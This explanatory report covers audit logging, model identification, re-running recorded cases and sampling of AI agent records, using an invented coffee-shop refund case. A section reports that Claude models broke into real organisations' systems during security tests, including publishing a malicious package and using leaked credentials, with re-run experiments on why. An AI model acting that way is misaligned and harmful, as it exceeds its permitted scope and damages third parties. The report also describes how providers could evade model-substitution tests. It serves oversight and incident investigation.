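Engineers can already link events within one company using OpenTelemetry, a widely known open-source project that gives software a common format for reporting its activity. Its basic unit is the span, which describes one operation, such as a model call, and can carry a trace identifier and the identifier of its parent span. The project has also been developing standard fields for generative AI.

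OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* require software to record the operation and provider names for each agent run. Software should also record the agent's name and version, the conversation's identifier and the requested model when they are available. The conventions recommend recording the temperature, token counts and the model that responded. They also include a field for the seed, a number that controls the random draws, but according to its description, using the same seed only makes the same result more likely.

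The system instructions and the messages sent to the model are "opt-in" fields, which software records only if someone turns them on. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* says that the full content of prompts, responses, tool calls and tool results is also opt-in. A shop that kept the defaults would have an accurate log showing that the service agent ran, which model it used, how long it took and that no error occurred, but the log would not explain the refund.

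Logs may also omit the text of retrieved documents. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, both the search query and the documents are opt-in, and each document's entry should contain at least an identifier and a relevance score. An engineer could turn on the document field, record only this minimum and store no text. An investigator using the log would then find the Christmas page, including the heading that the model never received.

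The conventions also cover little about authority. TinyFish, a software vendor, points out that the fields for an agent's identifier, name and version show which software ran but not who authorised it or under what constraints. The shop would have to add that information itself.

These fields may still change. The agent conventions have the status "Development", and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* says the project has moved its generative AI work to a separate repository. TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, says that repository is also still in development and advises engineers to keep track of the version they adopt. Otherwise, a team comparing logs from before and after an update could mistake a renamed field for a change in its agent.

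### Draft formats at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards, has several proposals for agent audit records but no agreed standard. Kühlewind and Birkholz published the current version of their architecture on 7 September 2026 as an individual draft, meaning no IETF group has adopted it. It expires on 11 March 2027 unless they replace it. Sharif's draft, from August, is also an individual draft. The IETF also hosts a draft called the Governance Audit Record, which is meant to give regulators evidence that a company governed its agents' sessions.

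In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session on forming a working group (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). Kühlewind argued that logs, traces and authorisation systems each capture part of what an agent does, but that they have no common way to connect a user's intent with delegation, permissions and actions across organisations. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, though it held a session that month on forming a group for agent communication protocols in general (IETF, *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, 2026).

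The drafts differ on how much content to keep. Sharif's draft requires records to include the agent and its version, the session, the type of action, the outcome and the time, but the model's identifier is optional. Audit records in this format contain hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the data, and must not contain raw inputs or outputs. A company that wants the originals for debugging must store them in a separate system.

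If the coffee shop kept only hashes, it could confirm that a passage found in a backup was exactly the one the model had received, but it could not recover the passage if nobody had kept a copy. Hashes also protect some information poorly. Anyone who knew the order number and the format of the tool call could find the refund amount by hashing the call with each of the 20,000 amounts from 1p to £200 and looking for a match.

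Sharif claims that the format maps directly to the EU AI Act and other standards, but the mapping is worth checking. The August draft gives August 2026 as the start of the Act's logging duty, although the EU had postponed it a month before the draft. It also wrongly describes ISO/IEC 24970, the draft standard on logging, as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems.

### Recording how people delegated, checked and corrected the work

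A log could contain every input, output and tool call from the refund and still leave out much of what the staff did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs are not enough to comply with the Act when people and high-risk systems work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear responsibilities, poor delegation or oversight, or uncorrected mistakes.

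The paper proposes a minimum interaction trace with six kinds of information. The examples from the refund case are illustrations, not the paper's own.

| Information | Example from the refund case |
|---|---|
| Transfers of authority | The shop lets the agent propose refunds and gives staff the final decision above £150 |
| The system's declared and observed roles | The agent officially advises, but staff accept everything it proposes |
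| Oversight checkpoints | A staff member reviews the refund before payment |
| Repair episodes | The accountant spots the mistake, and the shop corrects its help pages |
| Grounding signals | Whether the staff member saw the passage behind the proposal |
| Ownership of the final decision | The staff member, the shop's manager, or nobody in particular |

Any good record of a human approval would include some of this. The observed role is a more useful addition because a single run can't establish it. If staff approved all 400 of last month's proposals, half of them in under five seconds, the agent was probably making the decisions in practice. To find this out, the shop would need approval times for every proposal, including those that caused no complaint.

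Repairs are easy to leave out of the record because they often happen outside the logged run. The accountant might report the refund by email, and a colleague might fix the help page without linking the change to run 81. An auditor would then see the mistake but not the correction, and could not tell how long other customers had received the wrong answer.

The paper supports its case with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in 2024 after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The case shows why responsibility can matter more than technical detail. An ordinary transcript could establish what the chatbot wrote, but the airline disputed whether it was responsible for it. But the tribunal settled that dispute without an interaction trace, and neither example tests whether the extra fields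 help investigators reach better conclusions.

The claim that the Act already requires an interaction trace goes further than Article 12's general wording on traceability, although AESIA's non-binding guide gives it some support. The practical case for keeping such a trace is stronger than the legal one.

### Records built around a single decision

Another approach is to make the decision the unit of record. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, builds on a schema for financial systems that detect fraud. Each record has six groups of properties:

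- the context of the decision, including the data available
- the logic that produced it, such as rules or a model
- its boundary with other systems
- indicators of its quality
- any human override
- its timing and evidence that the record is intact

Solozobov illustrates the difference between repeating a decision and judging it. A model gives a transaction a fraud score of 0.72, and the system lets it through because only scores of 0.75 or more go to review. The transaction later proves fraudulent. An engineer could repeat the decision with the input, the model and the threshold, but judging it also requires knowing why the threshold was 0.75 and whether that suited this type of transaction.

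Solozobov then compares how well four kinds of system can fill in the six groups. Systems that follow fixed rules fill five automatically and the last partly, because rules alone do not produce the data that protects a record's integrity. Systems that combine rules with a machine-learning model cover the groups partially, while models with human reviewers but no such rules cover very little. Solozobov finds that agents cannot fully fill any of the six groups and gives three reasons.

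"Decision diffusion" means there may be no single point of decision. In the refund case, the search software selected the passages, the model relied on one of them, the amount check did not cover the date, and a staff member clicked a button. "Evidence fragmentation" means the evidence is held in different places, such as the shop, the model provider and the payment company. "Responsibility ambiguity" means it is unclear who is responsible for the outcome.

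The score of zero comes from Solozobov's analysis of types of system, not from tests on real logs. It is no reason for the shop not to record the time of the refund or the staff member's approval, since it can record both. The analysis is more persuasive as a warning against forms with a single field for "the decision". Linked records of each step suit an agent better, because an investigator can find the step that went wrong without having to say in advance which one was decisive.

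Recording more fields would not remove every doubt about the human review. Solozobov notes that the schema cannot distinguish a reviewer who considered a case from one who completed the review without considering it. An approval within four seconds is suspicious, but a reviewer who took four minutes may have spent that time away from the case.

### The costs of fuller capture

The fields most useful for explaining the refund are also the most sensitive. The input contains the customer's message, order history and perhaps a complaint about health or money. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that the identifiers also reveal information, because a company that receives a trace identifier and a chain of actors can learn who took part earlier in the job, roughly how large the job was and how its parts fit together. They suggest encrypting the identifiers for particular auditors, or using different identifiers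 for different companies where nobody needs to link them. Either measure makes it harder for anyone else to link the records.

Storage costs can also grow faster than the work, because the model receives the earlier text again at every step. If an agent's input starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 with each step, a harness that saves the full input every time stores 21.9 million tokens over 200 steps. A harness that saves the starting text and each addition once stores 209,000, about a hundredth as much. An investigator can rebuild the input to any step from those pieces, provided that the harness also records their order and any deletions or summaries, since many harnesses shorten old text to make room. Without a record of those changes, the investigator may rebuild an input that contains a passage the model no longer had.

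Writing a record before each action adds a small delay and a new way for the service to fail. If the log is unavailable, the shop must either stop paying refunds or pay them without a record. The shop might reasonably stop payments of £180 but let the agent keep answering questions about opening hours.

Logging also takes staff time. If staff approve 300 refunds a day and spend 30 seconds explaining each one, the explanations take two and a half hours. Within a week, many would probably shrink to "OK". The shop could save most of that time by asking for a reason only when a refund exceeds a set amount or conflicts with the delivery date, while automatically saving what the staff member saw in every case.

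## Identifying the exact system and re-running a recorded case

The event records of the coffee-machine refund would normally name the model behind the shop's agent. But a name such as GPT-4 identifies a product, and the company that runs it can replace almost all of it without changing the name. To find out why the agent proposed the refund, or how often it would do so again, an investigator needs the exact combination of model, software and settings that was running at 10:06 on 4 March.

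### Why a product name does not identify a system

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same 1,000 numbers, half of them prime. Accuracy at judging whether each number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. The March version followed the instruction to reason step by step, and its answers averaged 638 characters. The June version's answers averaged four characters and called almost every number composite, so it was right about half the time. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 50% to 76% over the same months.

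OpenAI offered the two versions of GPT-4 as separate snapshots, so logging the snapshot's date would have distinguished them. But even a precise version name may not identify the model that ran. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) reports that on 29 January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Together listed the switch in its public changelog. A customer who logged only the requested name would have recorded the same name on 28 and 30 January for two different models.

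The software around a model can also change while the model stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues recount that on three occasions in 2025, altered system prompts reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot on X. That year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure also degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their worst, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, so two customers using the same model in the same minute could have received answers from different systems.

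### The configuration manifest

The configuration manifest behind each event record needs an identifier for every component that changes whenever the component does. For the shop's agent, the manifest would cover the following:

| Component | What the manifest pins | How an unrecorded change could affect the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The weight files, their numerical precision, and the tokenizer that converts text to tokens | A compressed version of the model might misread the returns policy |
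| System prompt | The full text and the template that inserts customer details | A new line might urge the agent to settle complaints quickly |
| Safety filters | The filter's version, rules and thresholds | A looser amount check might pass more refunds |
| Tools | The description of each tool and the version of the software behind it | A new description might present refunds as suitable for any return |
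| Retrieval index | The documents, and the software that splits and ranks them | New splitting software might cut off the heading about Christmas |
| Harness | The code, including its rules for memory and for shortening old text | The agent might lose the delivery date |
| Serving software | The program that runs the model, its libraries and its default settings | Rounding might differ enough to change a token |
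| Hardware | The type and number of processors, and which server answered | Rounding might differ, or one server might have a faulty setup |

The identifiers can be version numbers, but those depend on someone remembering to update them. Content hashes avoid that problem, because changing even a comma in a file changes its hash. The shop's software can hash each component, put the eight hashes in a list, and hash the list. Each event record then needs only that last hash.

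Suppose mistaken refunds start on 4 March. Records from 3 March carry a manifest hash beginning 9c41, and records from 4 March carry one beginning e07b. An engineer compares the two manifests and finds that seven entries match but the retrieval index differs. The engineer then opens both indexes, which is possible only if the shop kept copies, and discovers that new software has been cutting headings off passages.

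If the shop rents its model from a provider, it cannot hash the weights and can record only the name and version that the provider reports. The provider could return a hash of its own manifest with every answer and show the contents to an investigator later, without publishing its system prompt or safety rules. The hash would have to come with each answer rather than once a day, because the Claude faults of 2025 affected only some requests.

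### Detecting silent changes from outside

Customers who cannot see a manifest can still test whether the model's answers have changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a comparison of two probability distributions. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model, $P$, and from the provider, $Q$, and then estimates a distance between them:

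$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\, y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

Here $k$ counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If answers from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, and answers from different sources agree at nine, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the provider runs the unmodified model, the distance should be close to zero.

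With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77%, meaning it detected a typical modification in about three out of four simulations. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints, each a particular provider's version of one of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights. The test does not identify the cause, which could be compression, a watermark or an error in the settings. It also requires a trusted copy of the model, which the public can get only if the weights are downloadable. For other models, a tester can compare a provider's answers only with its earlier ones.

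Later methods made continuous checking affordable. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They asked for one token in reply, with the probabilities of the leading candidates, and compared the averages over successive sets of 24 replies. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with downloadable weights, where users might expect more stability. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly. The 37 changes remain unconfirmed, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new serving software.

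Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned those probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 method needs only the tokens. It uses prompts whose two most probable first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that the model may return either one at temperature zero. A very small change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. Over 23 days, the method detected lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints, including Together's redirected Mistral model.

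A dishonest provider could recognise such odd prompts and send them to the genuine model while a cheaper one answered everybody else. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore requires any good test to resist this kind of evasion. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses providers that substitute a cheaper model for only a fraction of requests. Honest providers also use different temperatures, default system prompts and other settings, but these differences tend to shift all the answers together. API-TAIL therefore looks for individual answers that would be very unusual for the advertised model under any legitimate settings.

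The clearest evidence of substitution comes from resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The study tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. Eleven failed a test that identifies models by their characteristic answers, and three more differed substantially from the official versions. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The paper acknowledges that a failed identity test is evidence of a swap but not proof.

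All these methods test a service over a period, so they could show the shop that the provider's model probably changed between February and April. But if the provider sends one request in 20 to a cheaper model, no test in April can establish which model handled customer 2207's refund. For that, the shop needs an identifier that the provider recorded at the time.

### Why temperature zero can still give different answers

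Suppose the shop has a complete manifest and wants to repeat the agent's step exactly. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. The answer can still vary, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why.

Computers store these numbers to a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the order of additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,000 plus 8, which rounds to 1,010. A language model performs a huge number of additions to produce each token.

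The same request's additions can run in a different order depending on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch. With a large batch, each processor core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the partial totals. An identical batch would give identical results, but customers can't see or control which other requests are in it.

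Rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is most probable. But if two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can swap them, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

Thinking Machines measured the effect by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". That difference is harmless in a biography, but if an agent were almost equally likely to write "30 days" or "60 days" in its reasoning, the number of other customers online could affect whether it proposed a refund.

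The fix was to rewrite three kinds of operation that add up long lists of numbers, so that the order of additions is the same for every batch size. In one of them, ordinary software might divide 1,000 values into four groups of 250 or some other number of groups, depending on how many cores are free. The new version always uses groups of 256, with the remaining 232 in the last group. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

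The fix made the model slower. In a test with a smaller model on one graphics processor, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first version of the fix. Improving one operation reduced this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than normal. Thinking Machines had not put much effort into speed, so better engineering could probably narrow the gap. But a company could not turn on the slower mode only for investigations, because exact repetition requires the original run to have used it too. Changing the processor or software version can also alter the rounding.

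### What re-running can establish

Re-running a case means giving a model the recorded situation again, unchanged or edited, to see how often it acts the same way. An investigator might do this to verify a record, to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, or to test what caused it, and each purpose requires different information in the log.

Verifying a record is the most technically demanding use of a re-run. The investigator feeds the logged input to the same model and checks whether it produces the logged output. If the logged output is a refund request but an exact repetition produces a refusal, something in the log or the manifest is wrong. The check requires the complete input, the sampling settings, the seed for any random draws, and a manifest that covers the serving software and hardware. It doesn't require the shop's order database, because the log supplies the results of searches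 and other tool calls as the model received them. For the same reason, the check can't show whether those results were true.

The refund run used a temperature of 0.7 and no fixed seed, so nobody can repeat it exactly. The shop could instead have the model compute the probability of each token in the logged output. If a forger had replaced "£18" with "£180", the altered tokens might have very low probabilities. This check provides weaker evidence than an exact match, since genuine outputs also contain unlikely tokens.

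To estimate how often the agent would propose the refund, the investigator repeats the step many times and counts. Small rounding differences matter less here, because the aim is to measure variation. But a count of zero is easy to misread. Suppose that the shop re-runs the step 20 times and gets no refunds. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{20}$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

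$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

The agent could therefore still grant the refund in up to about one in seven runs. To bring that limit below 1%, the shop would need 299 runs without a refund. It should not count the original refund as an extra run, because it chose this case because of that refund.

To reproduce only the model's next action, the shop needs the logged input and the original model. To follow the agent for several more steps, it also needs to restore the environment as it stood on 4 March, including the order database, the help pages, the agent's memory and the date. It needs a stand-in for the payment company too, so that the re-run doesn't pay out a second £180. If the shop used today's database, the agent might see that order 5512 had already received a refund and refuse for a reason that did not exist at the time.

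To test a suspected cause, the investigator changes only one part of the input and compares how often the agent makes the mistake. In the refund case, the obvious change is to restore the missing heading on the Christmas passage. The token probabilities in the log implied that the agent would propose a refund in about 31 runs out of 100. If restoring the heading reduced this to two in 100, the missing heading would explain most of the refunds. If the rate stayed near 31, the shop would have to look for another cause, perhaps in the system prompt. The log must keep the parts of the input separate so that the investigator can edit one passage without changing the rest. Both sets of runs must also use the original model, because a different model might not make the same mistake for the same reason.

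### Anthropic's re-running experiments

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find hidden text. The models were told in the prompt that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise.

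In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that withdrew this account. Its researchers had taken the transcripts up to a chosen action, edited some of them, and let the models continue. A language model then graded whether each continuation contained that action. To follow a run for several steps, the researchers had a Claude model make up the tool results, so the re-runs could not reproduce the original environment perfectly.

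| Model | Edit to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to its plan | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%; actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | An explicit line stating that the host was live on the public internet | No uploads by the original route; 22% of runs looked for a simulated way to upload |
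| Claude Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope | 90% stopped when it came immediately before the action, 40% when it came three turns earlier, and none without it |
| Internal research model | None, from the point where it recognised a real company | 5.5% backed off within ten actions |
| Internal research model | A fictional name in place of the real company's | None backed off |
| Internal research model | Opening words added to its reasoning | 100% backed off if the words asserted that the situation was real, 14% if they were neutral, and none if they asserted a simulation |
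| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | About 69% acted against the real target |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A domain record showing a business several years old | About 67% acted against it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A banner on the target forbidding access | About 23% acted against it, nearly all only reading data |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A note in the user's turn prohibiting access | None acted against it |

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Its chain of thought repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Stronger signs that the internet was real changed what the model wrote but had little effect on its actions, which suggests that its belief in a simulation was not what allowed it to go ahead.

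The researchers also showed the tool results from the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly described new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the signs, but it interpreted them differently in the middle of a long attack. Similarly, the reminders of scope lost much of their effect after a few more turns of the model's own activity.

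The most reassuring result in the July report came from the internal research model, the most recent of the three, which stopped by itself after recognising a real company. Anthropic called this consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately. The stop seems to have been partly luck, because the same model usually carried on when re-run from the same point. Changing the instructions had a much larger effect. When the researchers told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it ended the task every time within four turns of losing its original target.

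The control runs, which used neutral opening words, produced a rate of 14%, compared with 5.5% for the unedited transcript, so inserting any text may change the model's behaviour somewhat. Asserting that the company was real still had a clear effect.

Claude Opus 4.7 instead recognised that it had reached a real company, but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack because the company was reachable from the test network and shared a name with the fictional target. Adding evidence that the company was real therefore did not change how often the model attacked, but adding a note that prohibited access reduced attacks to zero. The published percentages are consistent with 48 runs for each edit. If so, the true attack rate after the note could still be as high as about 6%.

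Anthropic concluded that it should not have made strong claims in July about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and its early analysis was limited. It now attributes the attacks to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. It changed its explanation partly because of the re-runs. The researchers had also read the chains of thought more closely, questioned the models at different points in the transcripts, and examined the models' internal activity, though they describe the evidence from internal activity as weak.

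The correction does not establish that Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real systems. The researchers found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and it gave up the original upload once it was told unambiguously that the host was real. The weaker hints may simply have failed to convince it. Re-runs that start partway through a transcript also include whatever the model had already done, which may encourage it to continue. Anthropic puts more trust in chains of thought and answers to questions than in re-running, because researchers have more experience in interpreting them. The experiments do undermine the claim that a sincere belief in a simulation is enough to explain the attack.

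The researchers then placed nine Claude models at the same decision points for a single turn. On Mythos 5's transcript, Mythos 5 declined to proceed in about 23% of runs, while its successor Mythos 5.1 declined in about 85%. Claude Opus 5 declined every time on that transcript but almost never on the transcript from the internal research model. The newer models were continuing another model's text, so these figures may not show how they would behave in an incident of their own.

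### Keeping the weights of retired models

These experiments were possible only because Anthropic had kept the models. Its comparison included several that newer releases had overtaken, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It also covered a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 (a version saved partway through training). Anthropic discovered that incident only in August, then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Because the checkpoint still existed, the researchers could ask it what it took its targets to be. With only the transcript, they could have read the model's reasoning but not tested it.

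A promise to keep every released model would not have covered two of the four incidents, which involved an early checkpoint and an internal research model. A better rule would be to keep any version that has acted as an agent with access to tools, for at least as long as the company keeps its transcripts.

Storage is a modest part of the cost. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Keeping the model usable is harder, because someone must also preserve the tokenizer, the serving software and suitable hardware, or accept small differences in rounding. A thief could also steal a stored copy, but companies can reduce that risk by keeping old weights offline and loading them only for an approved investigation.

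Unless a model's weights are public, customers and outside investigators need the provider's help to re-run a recorded case. The provider can let them submit inputs and receive outputs without giving them the weights. In July, Anthropic was discussing this kind of access with METR as part of an independent review. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had transcripts but no access to the main model involved, so they could not test their explanations by running it.

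When a provider retires a model, redirecting requests to a replacement is more dangerous than returning an error, because with an error the customer at least knows that re-running is no longer possible. Someone who tried to re-run an old case on Together's Mistral model after 29 January would have received normal-looking answers from its replacement. If requests for Mythos 5 had been similarly redirected to Mythos 5.1, re-running Mythos 5's transcript would have made it seem that Mythos 5 usually stopped, when in fact it usually went ahead.

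## Choosing which records to keep and read

An investigator can re-run a case only after somebody has found it. The coffee shop learned of its mistaken refund because an accountant noticed the payment, but most faults never appear in the accounts. A company has to look for them in its records, and it usually has too many to read. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, collected 6,390 transcripts from one set of security tests, many of them over 10,000 words long. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about two years of full-time work to read 6,390 transcripts of 10,000 words each. Anthropic's largest search covered 481 million transcripts, which would take about 4,000 working years to read at one minute each.

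### Storing records and reading them

A company first decides which records to store, and later which stored records a person or a program should read. A bad decision about reading is easy to reverse, because a transcript that nobody opened in March may still be there in August. But if the company stores only one conversation in ten, nobody can ever examine the other nine.

Text is also much easier to store than to read. A 10,000-word transcript is about 60 kilobytes, so a million would fit on a phone if the harness doesn't save the same text again at every step. Privacy is often a better reason than disk space to store less.

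Both decisions start from a list of records. The sampling frame is the set of records that someone actually samples or searches, and a coverage gap is activity missing from that set. Suppose the shop's agent also answers the telephone, through separate software with its own log. A sample from the chat log, however large, would include none of the calls.

### Random, stratified and triggered samples

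In a simple random sample, every record has the same known chance of selection. Suppose the shop's agent handles 100,000 conversations a month, of which 2,000 end in a refund. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 refunds. It would give a fair picture of ordinary conversations and might turn up faults nobody had thought to look for. But if 50 conversations that month contained a serious mistake, the sample would have about a 60% chance of missing all of them.

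A stratified sample divides the records into groups and draws from each at its own rate. The shop could read 500 of the refunds and 500 of the other 98,000 conversations. Reviewers would do the same amount of work but see 25 times as many refunds. The shop has to choose groups that software can recognise without reading the text, such as refunds, new customers or conversations after a software update.

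Triggered selection picks records because something happened in them, such as a complaint, a safeguard alarm or a high score from a classifier (a program that sorts records into categories). It usually finds the most faults per hour of reading, but it finds only those that set off the trigger. A shop that read only the conversations behind complaints would have missed the £180 refund, because customers seldom complain about getting a refund.

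A broken trigger can also make it look as if there are no problems, because it raises no alarms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for eleven months. Anyone relying on those filters' alarms to choose which chats to read would have had none to follow. The usual protection is a small random sample of the records that set off no trigger, because sampling doesn't depend on the trigger working.

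### Deciding at the start of a run or after it ends

Head sampling means deciding at the start of a run whether to record it. For example, when a customer sends a first message, the software uses a random number to decide whether to record the whole conversation. This saves memory because the software never holds text that it will later discard.

Head sampling is also easy to coordinate between companies. If the shop and its payments firm both calculate the decision from the shared trace identifier, they keep records of the same runs. If each company instead picked one run in ten independently, only one run in a hundred would have complete records at both.

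Nobody knows at the start which conversations will go wrong, so a shop that records one in ten will have no record of the conversations behind about 90% of its mistaken refunds.

Tail sampling waits until a run is over to decide whether to keep its record. The software stores everything temporarily, then might keep every conversation that involved a refund and one in a hundred of the others. Each organisation involved has to hold its part of the record until it learns the decision.

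Agents make this harder because their runs can be very long. Anthropic reports that the runs in which Claude models broke into outside systems each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Temporary storage that held only the last hour would have discarded the start of each run long before the run ended. A crash could also erase the temporary copy, and runs that crash are often the ones engineers most want to read.

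Even the end of a run can be too early to decide which records to keep. The accountant noticed the coffee-machine refund only after the payment, long after the conversation had ended in an apparently normal way. The shop could choose a small random share of conversations at the start and keep them regardless of what happens. It could hold the rest for a fixed period and save any that a trigger or complaint flagged in that time. The shop could then use the random share to make estimates about all its conversations and the triggers to find individual cases.

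### Estimating a total from an uneven sample

Once a company samples some groups more heavily than others, it can't simply count the faults that reviewers find. It has to give each one a weight. The standard method is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952:

$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $S$ is the set of records that reviewers read, and $y_i$ is 1 if record $i$ contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't. The inclusion probability $\pi_i$ is the known chance that the selection process picks record $i$. A record with a one-in-20 chance of selection counts as 20 records, because on average it represents itself and 19 others that nobody read.

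The estimate is correct on average. Let $I_i$ be 1 if the process selects record $i$ and 0 otherwise, so that its average value is $\pi_i$. Over all $N$ records:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{T}] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}[I_i]\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

The last sum is the true number of violations. The probabilities cancel only if none of them is zero. If the shop stores only conversations with complaints, all the others have an inclusion probability of zero, and weighting the stored records can't account for violations in them.

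In the stratified sample above, each refund had a 500 in 2,000 chance of being selected, so its weight is 4. Each of the remaining conversations had a 500 in 98,000 chance, so its weight is 196. If reviewers find ten mistakes among the refunds and two among the rest, the estimate for the month is 10 × 4 + 2 × 196, or 432. Most of that total comes from two conversations, so the estimate is imprecise. It is still much better than the unweighted estimate, which would scale 12 mistakes in 1,000 records up to 1,200 for the month.

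The software should write the inclusion probability into each record when it selects the record, because sampling rates change. Suppose a shop stores one conversation in 100 until 15 March, when an engineer raises the rate to one in 20. Reviewers later read everything stored that month and find ten mistakes from each half of the month. The correct estimate of the month's total mistakes is 10 × 100 + 10 × 20, or 1,200. An analyst who applied the current rate to the whole month would get 400.

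Several selections may also affect the same record. If the shop stores one conversation in ten and reviewers read one in five of those, the inclusion probability is one in 50. If a conversation can enter the sample through either of two independent draws, with chances of 10% and 5%, its inclusion probability is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%. An analyst can calculate this later only if the log lists every rule that could have selected the record, including those that did not.

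A count of all conversations, stored or not, helps check the sample, because the weights of the sampled records should add up to roughly that count. In the stratified example, they add up to 500 × 4 + 500 × 196, which is exactly 100,000. If they added up to 70,000, some records would probably be missing or have the wrong probability recorded.

### The rule of three

If reviewers find no violations, the estimator gives a total of zero, however few records they read. A company also needs to know how many violations could exist despite a clean sample. The 95% upper limit comes from the same equation as for the shop's 20 re-runs without a refund, where $p$ is now the share of records that contain a violation and $n$ is the number of random records read:

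$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a random sample of records contains no cases of a problem, the 95% upper confidence limit on the problem's rate is about three divided by the sample size. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A sample of 300 records with no cases puts the limit at about 1%, and a sample of 3,000 puts it at about 0.1%. The approximation is good even for small samples. For 20 records, it gives 15%, while the exact figure is 14%.

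The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they notice only 80%, the limit rises by a quarter, to 3/(0.8*n*). The rule also assumes that the records are independent and chosen at random. The shop would learn much less from a thousand conversations with the same ten customers than from conversations with a thousand different people.

### A classifier that flags 1% of runs

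Suppose a company has 1,000,000 agent runs, and a classifier flags 10,000 of them as possible violations of the company's rules. Reviewers read 500 of the flagged runs and 1,000 of the rest, both chosen at random.

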